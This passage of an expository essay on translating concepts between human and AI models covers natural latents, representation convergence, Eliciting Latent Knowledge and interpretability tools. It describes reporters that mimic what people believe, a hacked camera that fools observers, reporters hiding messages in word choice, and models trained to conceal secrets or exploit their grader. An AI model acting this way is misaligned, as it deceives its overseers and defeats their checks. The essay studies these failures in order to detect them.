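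A more serious difficulty is the assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. They only have to agree about the two observations, so a person and a much more capable AI system might meet this condition in areas that people already predict well. But nobody's predictions are exactly alike, and the discussion under *Natural Latents* acknowledges that the theorems aren't always robust when the agreement is only approximate. A version based on Solomonoff's theory of induction, which weighs hypotheses by the length of the programs that produce them, is more robust.

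Suppose Alice thinks that one coin in a million lands heads 80 per cent of the time and the rest land heads 20 per cent of the time. Bob thinks they all land heads 20 per cent of the time. Their predictions are almost identical, and on average Alice's uncertainty about the bias is only 0.00002 bits, so by the theorem's measure Bob's model leaves out almost nothing. Then a coin lands heads 80 times in the morning. Alice expects about 80 heads in the afternoon, while Bob still expects about 20. If Alice wants only the rare coins, Bob lacks the concept that matters to her. An agent that searched for or manufactured rare coins would make such cases common.

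The theorem also guarantees only that a function exists. Bob's mediator could be the morning's results, encrypted with a key that only he has. The encrypted results determine the bias as surely as the plain ones do, but we couldn't recover the bias from them without his key. To use the translation, we need a function short enough to find and quick enough to compute.

It is also unclear how many of the things people value are redunds. One reader of the theorem remarks that we often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining. The engraved plaque from the pointers problem is an example, since nothing we will ever observe shows whether it was on the spacecraft. Whether a room is warm is much easier to determine. A friend's happiness is probably in between, because her face, her voice and what she does next week are all evidence of it, but none is conclusive.

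### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorem leaves open how many human concepts are natural latents. Wentworth writes in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that everyday abstraction usually means summarising the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away. A driver needs to know that a bridge is closed, but very little about its bolts. He hypothesises that most human concepts work like this, and that a wide range of minds converge on roughly the same ones.

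Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect convergence. A natural latent contains no more information than it needs to explain how the observations are related, so a predictor with limited capacity has a reason to use it. It also contains everything that each observation reveals separately, so it suits a mind that can't rely on any one input. They also note that babies learn words from a handful of examples. A child who hears "dog" twice can't have ruled out every strange category that fits both occasions, so she must already have had a short list of possible meanings.

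The example of the child is better evidence about human brains, which are all built alike, than about minds in general. Artificial neural networks are a harder test of whether concepts correspond, and researchers can look inside them.

### Do trained systems converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as AI models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if their designs differ or one learns from pictures and another from text. A model represents each item as a point in a many-dimensional space. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis by measuring whether two models place the same items close together. Larger and better models tended to match more closely.

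In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues showed that one can sometimes translate between such spaces without any examples of the same passage represented in both. Their method, vec2vec, converts the points that one text model produces into those of another. Like de Blanc's procedure, it relies on the structure of the two collections. Its success suggests that they are much less symmetrical than the ring of identical rooms, where nothing distinguished one match from another. But both models had learned from text that people wrote, so we can't tell from this whether an agent that learned from something very different would have the same structure.

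The growing agreement that Huh and colleagues found may be partly an artifact of model size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that making a network deeper or wider can by itself raise its similarity scores. They correct for this by estimating the score expected by chance. For example, if one model takes pictures as input and the other takes their captions, we can shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, then calculate the similarity again. Only the amount by which the real score exceeds the shuffled scores is evidence of agreement.

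After this correction, the convergence in measures that compare whole spaces largely disappears, but agreement about which items are neighbours remains. Two models may both place a sheep next to a goat but differ greatly in how far apart they put them, and disagree about whether animals as a group are closer to plants or to vehicles. Gröger and colleagues call their more modest claim, that models converge on shared neighbourhoods, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

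Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, question the correction. The reported similarity is often the highest across all of a network's layers, and they show that calibrating such a maximum can itself remove the trend. Convergence on a larger scale is therefore still an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that kept their trend differ from the others in more than scale. Some measures compare which items are related, and others compare how far apart the items are.

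Others object to the conclusion drawn from the agreement. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may converge on a shared statistical account of whatever generates their data, but finds no justification for inferring that they have found a single underlying reality. Some of the agreement might come from accidental correlations that both models learned. If every photograph of a sheep shows grass, two models might agree perfectly about "sheep" and both mean "sheep or grass". The paper recommends looking at what a system does with its representations to determine what they are about.

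Natural latents don't require distances to match. Alice's model has two values for the coin's bias, and Bob's has 101 values for the number of heads. No measure of distance would make the two sets look alike, but her value is a function of his. So a loss of large-scale similarity doesn't show that concepts fail to translate, nor do shared neighbourhoods show that they succeed, because two items can be neighbours for different reasons. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, one author warns that anyone who tries to apply the theory directly to language models is probably very confused.

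### Picking the odd one out

Models can also agree with each other and disagree with people. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes Google DeepMind research in which people and vision models picked the odd one out of three pictures. Both picked the birthday cake over a tapir and a sheep. But when the pictures showed a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people picked the starfish, while most of the models picked the cat because they gave more weight to superficial features such as background colour and texture. The researchers found this kind of mismatch in many vision models, including some trained without labels.

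They then tried to correct it. People have made millions of odd-one-out judgements for a collection called THINGS, but it has only a few thousand images, and a large model trained on so few soon forgets other skills. So the researchers froze a large vision model and trained a small adapter on top of it to imitate people's choices. They used the adapted model to generate millions of human-like judgements about a million other images, then trained other models on those judgements.

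The retrained models agreed with people much more often, including on a new set of questions. They were also less certain about choices that took people longer. They got better at ordinary tasks too, such as learning a new category from one picture.

Because the model was frozen and a small adapter can't supply much knowledge about animals, the model must already have distinguished a starfish from a mammal but given the distinction too little weight. This is encouraging for a translator, since changing the weight of a concept is easier than supplying a missing one. But finding the right weights took millions of human judgements about photographs of familiar objects, on which people mostly agree, and nobody has a comparable collection of judgements about carbon-14 diamonds.

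### When a missing concept distorts the others

The walker whose model contained only "rain" could not discover from his own model that he was missing a distinction. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that can sometimes detect such a gap by comparing a person's concepts with features inside a trained model.

In one thought experiment, a man thinks the Earth is flat and describes places by their distances from the North and South Poles. He expects that moving towards one pole takes him away from the other. Then someone dives into the ocean and gets closer to both. The flat-earther has no concept of depth, so his two trusted concepts seem to contradict each other.

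In the test, one system answers a question using only concepts that people have named, such as the two distances. Another picks out features of the same data without any labels. Let $Z_{12}$ be the similarity between the two named concepts, and let $S_{1j}$ and $S_{2j}$ be their similarities to an unlabelled feature $j$. The three are frustrated if

$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{12}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_{1j}\,S_{2j}).$$

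For the flat-Earther, the distances are negatively related to each other. Both are also negatively related to depth, and the product of those two negative relations is positive, so its sign differs from that of the direct relation between the distances. The similarities count only differences that affect the answer to the question. Ordinary geometrical similarity, which counts all differences alike, didn't detect the frustration in any of the experiments.

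Parisini and colleagues first tried the test on 600 artificial datasets in which they controlled how a hidden concept was related to the known ones. When the hidden concept worked against the relation between the known concepts, the system that used only named concepts became less accurate and learned a distorted version of that relation. A system without this restriction did about equally well whether the hidden concept opposed or reinforced the relation, so the questions themselves hadn't become harder.

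They then used 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic. Positive and negative sentiment are inversely related in these headlines, but emotional intensity tends to rise with both. The frustration between positive and negative sentiment was higher when the researchers left intensity out of the named concepts than when they included it. A second experiment, on telling gulls from terns, gave a similar result.

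The evidence from the real data is thin. Both comparisons had a p-value of 0.0488, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05, and each used ten versions of a system, trained on overlapping data. The researchers also knew which concept was missing because they had removed it. Discovering a concept that nobody has thought of would be a harder test.

The method can't detect every gap, either. If the Earth really were flat, digging downwards wouldn't change the relation between the two distances, and the traveller would see no contradiction. Similarly, if carbon monoxide had no effect on the relation between temperature and humidity, it would cause no frustration in a model that contained only those two, even if there were enough of it to kill a person.

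### Would a strong AI have our concepts?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that superhuman AI would very probably kill everyone, has written that such a system wouldn't build its thoughts from the concepts we use. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth concludes that giving up the natural abstraction hypothesis is the smallest change to his own beliefs that would make him roughly agree with Yudkowsky. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is right about this at 10 to 20 per cent.

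Wentworth argues that if the hypothesis fails badly, most plans for making powerful AI safe also fail. We couldn't give the system our values or rely on it to follow our instructions, because neither would translate faithfully into its concepts. If it aimed to keep humans alive, it would use its own nearest equivalent of "human", and might replace us with something that fits that category and uses fewer resources. Even if a translation existed, it might be so long that building it in would require extraordinary precision. If the hypothesis is mostly right, most of our concepts have short translations, and the plans are worth trying again.

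In the comments, Yudkowsky takes a less sweeping view than the one Wentworth attributes to him. He wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in a powerful AI. He expects its concepts to differ more from ours when they are about what one can do with things, and more still when they depend on the thinker's own mind. His example is "easy to understand", which we tend to treat as a property of an explanation, although it depends on the kind of effort we need to understand something. An AI that experiences nothing like effort might instead sort problems by which of several methods work on them. He thinks human values depend heavily on human minds in this way.

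This fits the examples in this debate fairly well. A robot that minimises the amount of blue in the world has a goal about something outside itself. People care about whether they are happy or in pain, and about having some control over their futures. These things are hard to define without referring to how people work.

One commenter answers that a concept can depend on human minds and still be useful to anyone who wants to predict humans. Treating people as if they pursue goals is an efficient way to predict what they will do, and it may even help to know what they would want after more thought. Knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps us predict the mistakes students will make. Similarly, knowing what people are trying to express might help a system predict their confused attempts to say what they value.

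The theorem gives this answer some support. Suppose two groups of 500 people each read the same set of proofs, and either group's average reading times clearly show which proofs people find hard. Any system that predicts both groups correctly, and has a mediator that explains why their times are related, must contain enough information to recover how hard the proofs are for people. The system doesn't need to feel effort itself. But this works because there are two groups of readers to observe, and we have no such evidence of what people would value after a thousand years of reflection. Another commenter doubts that there is a definite answer for an AI to find, since what people say they value, what they pursue and what they would endorse on reflection don't form a coherent whole.

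Even a perfect match between concepts wouldn't make an AI care about the right one. AIXI-atomic makes the same predictions as a quantum physicist, so by Wentworth and Lorell's theorem we should be able to recover the temperature of a room from its model. It would still care only about diamonds in an imaginary universe. Yudkowsky suspects that more of the disagreement is about how to make an AI care about the right concept. He doubts that machine learning can reliably aim a system at a goal its builders choose, even if the system has a simple equivalent of that goal. Wentworth doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either. One technique he mentions is "retargeting the search", which would mean finding the desired concept in a system, finding the part of the system that looks for plans, and pointing that part at the concept.

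## Reading the goals of AI systems

To point an AI system's planning at a concept, people first have to find that concept in the system's model. In most of the earlier examples, a machine or a neighbour tried to work out what a person wanted. Here people are the observers, and the AI system's unfamiliar model may predict the world better than they do.

### Two ways to answer a question

The obvious way to learn an AI system's goals is to ask it. In 2021, Paul Christiano considered what the system would have to do to answer in a person's terms. The person's model contains a set $S$ of possible histories of the world, probabilities $P$ for them, and a rule for what a camera would record in each. The system's model has its own histories $S'$, probabilities $P'$, and rule, and the two models have only the recordings in common.

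When the system sees a recording $\omega$, we would like it to work out what probably happened in its own terms, translate the result with a map $c: S' \to S$, and answer from that. Like de Blanc's $\phi$, this map runs from the unfamiliar model to the familiar one. But the system could also skip the translation and predict what the person would conclude from the recording. For a question $q$, the two methods give

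$$\text{Answer}\bigl(q,\, c(P'(s' \mid \omega))\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Answer}\bigl(q,\, P(s \mid \omega)\bigr).$$

Suppose the recording shows a cat. Before watching it, the person gave a probability of 0.5 to a real cat in the room and 0.001 to a hacked camera showing a false one. After watching, she is 0.5/0.501, or 99.8 per cent, sure the cat is real. A system that predicts her conclusion will give the same answer even if its own model includes the hacker. In effect, it maps both the real cat and the false one to "there is almost certainly a cat".

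Training may favour this second method. People can reward only the answers they can check, and the two methods agree on those, so the choice may depend on which method is simpler. Translating requires the map $c$, which could be very complicated, while predicting the person's conclusions requires a copy of her model. Her model is probably fairly simple for how well it predicts, since people look for simple models that predict well, and nothing comparable has kept $c$ simple. Christiano considered this argument shaky, but he couldn't rule it out.

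Christiano was less worried about the information that $c$ throws away. If the person's model includes sickness but not bacteria, even a perfect translation leaves out bacteria. He tentatively thought that events we can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences we can understand. This seems right about carbon monoxide, since it eventually makes people ill. It is less clearly right about things people would value for their own sake once they knew about them, as the fruit picker might value the colours of apples. Christiano would leave such cases to people's future selves, so the translation has to protect people's ability to learn and deliberate.

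### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned this into a research problem, usually called ELK. Its example is an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another part searches for actions whose forecasts look good to people. The builders then add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

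They want the reporter to be a "direct translator", which uses a map like $c$. They fear it will be a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Suppose one plan locks the doors and saves the diamond 95 per cent of the time, with any theft visible on camera. Another plan lets a thief take the diamond but puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The direct translator gives the first plan a 95 per cent chance of keeping the diamond and the second a 0 per cent chance. The human simulator gives them 95 and 100 per cent, so a system that relies on it chooses the second plan.

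People can train the reporter only on cases they understand. If they label 1,000 such cases and get them all right, the direct translator and the human simulator both score 1,000. If they mislabel five, the direct translator scores 995, but the human simulator still scores 1,000 because it copies the mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to questions with clear answers about things people already understand, which excludes questions such as whether a diamond made of carbon-14 is a real diamond. They also look for a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method that fails in even one plausible situation. These counterexamples show that training might produce such failures, but they aren't evidence that it usually would.

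One remedy is to collect answers from someone who knows more than the camera shows. A trusted person could operate the vault and try to fool the others. Suppose people could think of a hundred software flaws, and she exploits one of them. An observer who checks three others will think the diamond is safe, so a reporter that copies the observer will get this case wrong. But a reporter could learn to check all hundred flaws in the human model and still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

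AI assistants might teach people about transistors first. But training a network to predict something may take much less computation than producing an explanation people can follow. A future system might predict how proteins fold long before anyone has enough computation to train one that explains it. Another proposal therefore has people adopt the best predictive model directly, whatever it is. In the worst case, that model contains nothing recognisable as a diamond, and people who adopt it have the same problem as de Blanc's agent.

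Christiano and colleagues call the remaining task ontology identification. They compare it to receiving the code of a simulation that contains us. We might recognise ourselves in the code within a few years, even if writing it would have taken us tens of thousands of years. They want a procedure that would work for any such code, but they don't have one.

### Penalising the wrong reporter

If more data can't separate the reporters, a penalty for complexity might. The human simulator has to contain an entire human model, whereas the direct translator needs only the links between that model and the predictor's. The penalty should therefore favour the translator when the predictor is small. The human model stays the same size as the predictor grows, but the set of links grows with every layer between the two descriptions, from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields. With a large enough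 predictor, the penalty favours the human simulator.

Penalizing computing time is more promising, because the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. It still fails if the training cases are easy enough to solve in the human model. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a cleverly chosen set of hard cases would help.

They also consider penalising a reporter for waiting until the predictor has finished its forecast of the video. The translator should be able to stop as soon as the predictor has established where the diamond is. But suppose a careful thief rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, we know people will believe the diamond is there, though the thief hasn't yet decided whether to steal it. A reporter asked whether the diamond is there can then save time by answering "yes" at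 once.

Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center, where they worked, invited other solutions. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Several proposals tried to favour the translator by rewarding varied answers, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. However, a reporter could also vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a different story consistent with the video each time.

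Rewarding answers that help a second AI system would rule out noise, but the reporter could then hide messages in its choice of words. Even if people restricted the wording, the reporter could send messages through answers that nobody can check, such as claims about what is happening on the far side of the Moon.

Another winning idea was to require similar answers in similar situations. Suppose a thief covers the lens with a false picture, taking one second the first time and half as long on each later attempt. By the tenth, the cover goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames of the video. The human simulator reports nine thefts and then suddenly reports that all is well, while the translator reports ten. This works if similar situations have similar representations in the predictor. It could fail if the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, because adding "not"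 barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning.

Abram Demski's winning proposal was to change the predictor's internal state until the reporter gave a different answer, then let the predictor recalculate everything that followed. This resembles Beckers and Halpern's condition for causal models. If the reporter's "diamond" corresponds to the real diamond, removing it from the predictor's state should have the effects a person would expect.

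Even the right reporter, a direct translator, may not be enough. *Is ELK enough?* describes cases where the diamond has a definite position and the plan contains all the information needed to find it, yet a direct translator would answer "yes" wherever the diamond was. For example, a predictor that has to forecast only the video might stop modeling the real vault once the camera's signal came from a simulation, which would leave no knowledge of the real diamond to translate.

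### Where would the values come from?

There is also a more general argument against fixing the translation with a narrow set of answers. Suppose a method takes a set of easy cases, which people can answer perfectly, and produces a reporter that is guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and that correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the set. We can add that case to the set, train another predictor and repeat the process. If we can always find a predictor that calculates something useful about the remaining cases, we can continue until the method has answered all of them.

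In some of those cases, we would no longer know how to apply our concepts. For example, a surgical plan might turn a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth, so it is unclear whether we should call it healthy. Nobody would mind the same change to the diamond, so the difference between the two cases lies in what we value about dogs and diamonds.

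A reporter that correctly extends "healthy" to mirrored dogs, or that stops extending it at the right point, would therefore seem to contain information about our values. But we gave it only a limited set of factual answers about ordinary dogs. Where did that information come from?

One reply is that the result came from the assumptions. Saying that the method never errs assumes that every case has a correct answer, including the mirrored dog. If we exclude cases where the question is unclear, the process can stop at a smaller set. Another reply is that a planner doesn't need an answer for every case. It can choose a plan that leaves the diamond in the vault and ignore plans that take the diamond apart and rebuild it.

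The second reply works well for vaults, where many acceptable plans involve only familiar situations. It works less well for a goal about the distant future, when most possible outcomes may be unfamiliar. The argument also isn't an impossibility proof. Nobody has shown that repeating the process would reach every case, and each round might add less than the one before. Still, the argument is a good reason to distrust a guarantee about mirrored dogs and carbon-14 diamonds that rests only on answers about ordinary dogs and diamonds.

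### The work in 2025 and 2026

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove an impossibility theorem that covers part of the problem. They use causal diagrams to describe the world and the system's beliefs about it, and they call an answer honest if it gives the value the system thinks most probable. A capable enough system with enough information is honest exactly when its answers are true, so rewarding true answers looks like a good way to train honesty.

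If the people who judge the answers make mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally will copy their judgements instead of answering honestly. If they make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that copies them. The second result assumes that the training method does not favour any one of several systems that perform equally well, so it does not rule out methods that examine how a system works inside.

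The theorem doesn't depend on a difference in ontology. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the system use the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. They point out that without this assumption it is hard even to define an honest answer. If someone asks about a variable that matches nothing in the system's model, it is unclear what it would mean for the system to report its belief.

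Most experiments avoid the difficulty by testing methods on secrets that the researchers chose. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trains models to use a fact (a secret word, a secret instruction or the user's gender) while denying that they know it. Another model then has to discover the fact. Researchers can score the result clearly because they already know the answer. But every secret they choose has a human description, so a method could succeed on every test and still fail to find a concept that people lack.

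The Alignment Research Center instead wants to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings and use the explanation to predict what the network will do in new situations. *Competing with sampling* describes the goal the Center adopted in 2025, to understand a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. Random testing is bad at finding rare failures. If a system misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1 per cent chance of catching it.

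An explanation of this kind might distinguish the two reporters without a complete translation. Both answer correctly in training, but one does so because of where the diamond is and the other because of what a person would believe. *Returning to ARC*, in which the centre's returning executive director explains its current plan, describes a similar case, a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. The plan depends on two bets: that everything a computation does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. He thinks the first is very likely true and gives the second less than even odds. He gives the centre about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

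*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objected that an explanation has to divide limited computing power among the many things a network does, and that nobody knows how to do this. A later reply says that the plan has become more concrete and no longer seems to require such a division. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* also reports that the newer approach has led to many concrete technical problems to work on, and to progress on them. This work has not solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, still listed in 2026 among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

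### Asking a system what it prefers

Where the vault's builders ask about facts, other researchers ask a system directly about its preferences. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave language models pairs of outcomes described in short sentences and asked which they preferred. They used 500 outcomes and fitted a utility to each. In their model, the utility of an outcome $x$ varies randomly around an average $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

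$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ converts the difference into a probability using the normal curve.

Larger models made choices that fitted such utilities better, and they came closer to valuing gambles at their expected utility. In the most widely reported result, the researchers calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

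Exchange rates like this depend on the assumption that the utility of saving $N$ people from a country is $a \ln N + b$. If $a$ is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them is $e^{(b_2 - b_1)/a}$, which is very sensitive to $a$. Suppose a model hardly responds to numbers, so that $a$ is 0.1, and has a slight bias of 0.23 towards one country. If each utility has a variance of 1, the model would choose that country only 56 per cent of the time when the numbers were equal, but the formula would still give an exchange rate of ten to one. This invented case shows that a large exchange rate can come from a system that doesn't treat "ten people" as ten times one person.

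The method also assumes that a system fills in the details missing from each description as people would. Suppose a system values everyone's access to clean water equally, and we ask whether it would rather give a well to a village in country A or one in country B. It believes that nine in ten villages in A already have clean water, compared with one in ten in B. It therefore thinks a well is nine times as likely to help a village in B, so it chooses B. An observer who doesn't know its beliefs makes the same mistake we made about the agent at the two doors, and concludes that the system values people in B nine times as much as people in A.

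We could detect the mistake by adding the missing fact, that neither village has clean water, and seeing whether the preference disappears. Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results were stable when they changed the wording, the language and the order of the options. Those checks show that the system treats different versions of a sentence alike, but the system could give every version the same unintended meaning.

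In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested a different assumption, that a model forced to choose has a preference to reveal. When they let GPT-4o give a neutral answer about lives in different countries, it mostly did. This weakens the claim that GPT-4o has a firm ranking of nationalities, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4o is indifferent, because a model may have learned that people approve of the answer "all lives are equal". To find out, we would have to test whether the ranking affects what it does when nobody mentions the comparison.

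### Looking inside

Mazeika and colleagues also found they could predict a model's fitted utilities from its activations, the internal numbers it calculates as it processes a sentence. A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept in activations. People train it on examples they have labelled, so its training has the same ambiguity as the reporter's in the vault.

Suppose a system's activations include a number $a$ for whether the diamond is present and a number $b$ for whether it looks present, each 0 or 1. The probe's score is $w_1a + w_2b$. In all the training examples $a = b$, so the data determine only the sum of the weights. A standard penalty on large weights sets both to 0.5. If the diamond is gone but a hacked camera still shows it, then $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, and the score is 0.5, midway between the scores for absent and present. If the system represents appearances twice as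 strongly, as $2b$, the same penalty gives weights of 0.2 and 0.4. The score in the hacked case is then 0.8, and the probe classifies the diamond as present.

The mistake would show up in examples where appearance and reality differ. In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues published datasets of such examples, in which a model has to distinguish real outcomes from tampered measurements. Their best methods beat simple ones on most datasets but did worse than would be possible with perfect labels.

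Some probes work in situations they weren't trained on. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment with a probe for deception in a large Llama model. The researchers trained the probe on simple true statements, with instructions to be honest or dishonest, and tested it on role-playing. At a threshold that gave false alarms for 1 per cent of ordinary responses, it detected 86.7 per cent of the deceptive ones. This is good evidence that the probe tracks something more general than its training sentences. But people had defined deception in both sets, so the test doesn't show how the probe would respond to a misleading answer that no person could recognise.

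Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels. They break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and people or language models then label each feature by looking at the passages that activate it. The label can easily be too narrow or too broad. For example, a feature labeled "diamonds" because all the passages examined mention diamonds might respond to anything valuable behind glass.

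Researchers can measure what the features leave out by rebuilding the activations from them and letting the model continue from the rebuilt version. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this for GPT-4 in 2024 with 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The lost ability must depend on something the features don't capture, and labeling the features may lose more information.

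In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such tools can reveal a goal. They trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using sparse features, the model's behaviour and its training data. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The three successes are encouraging because the teams hadn't been told the goal. But the researchers had taught the model its goal with documents written in English, so the goal was certain to have an English description.

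Newer tools describe activations in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes two of them. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder uses one network to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A poor reconstruction would show that the description left something out. A good one is weaker evidence that the description is accurate, because the two networks could develop a private code in which "diamond", for example, stands for something else.

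The same paper looks for failures in the oracles, using models trained to keep a word secret. It finds that fine-tuning can leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle fails to find a goal, the problem may therefore be in the oracle rather than the system it is reading. We can check for this by testing the oracle on systems whose goals we already know, though again these will mostly be goals that we can describe.

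### Learning a machine's concepts

When the human vocabulary is too small, people can try to enlarge it. In work first released in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and plays better than any person. To find candidate concepts, they looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated the lines of play it chose from promising ones it rejected.

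Many of these candidate concepts could have been meaningless or already familiar to chess players. The researchers therefore trained a weaker version of the program on positions that illustrated each concept, and kept the concept only if the training helped the weaker version choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions. They also dropped any concept that didn't fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

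Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to a second set, with no verbal explanation of the concepts, and then attempted a third set they hadn't seen. All four did better on the third set than on the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

The final puzzles do test for mistranslation, since a grandmaster who has learned the wrong lesson should often choose the wrong move. However, four people is a very small sample, and the smallest gain was about one extra puzzle. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing the solutions. A grandmaster might have learned a broader rule, such as to expect a surprising move, instead of the concept. A stricter test would use positions in which the broader rule and the concept recommend different moves.

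Chess also makes translation unusually easy, because the board, the legal moves and the definition of winning are the same for people and AlphaZero. The grandmasters were learning new ways to reach a goal they already understood. If a system had an unfamiliar goal, people could still study its choices and try to predict new ones, and their errors would show how much they had missed. This would work only for choices that are safe to let the system make, or that it makes in a simulation it can't distinguish from reality.

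*Constituting What Counts* (2026) proposes that people decide which lasting things matter, such as the diamond and the vault, and that the machine infer the processes involving those things. People then wouldn't have to learn the machine's concepts for those processes. But the machine would still have to find the diamond in its own model before it could report what was happening to the diamond.
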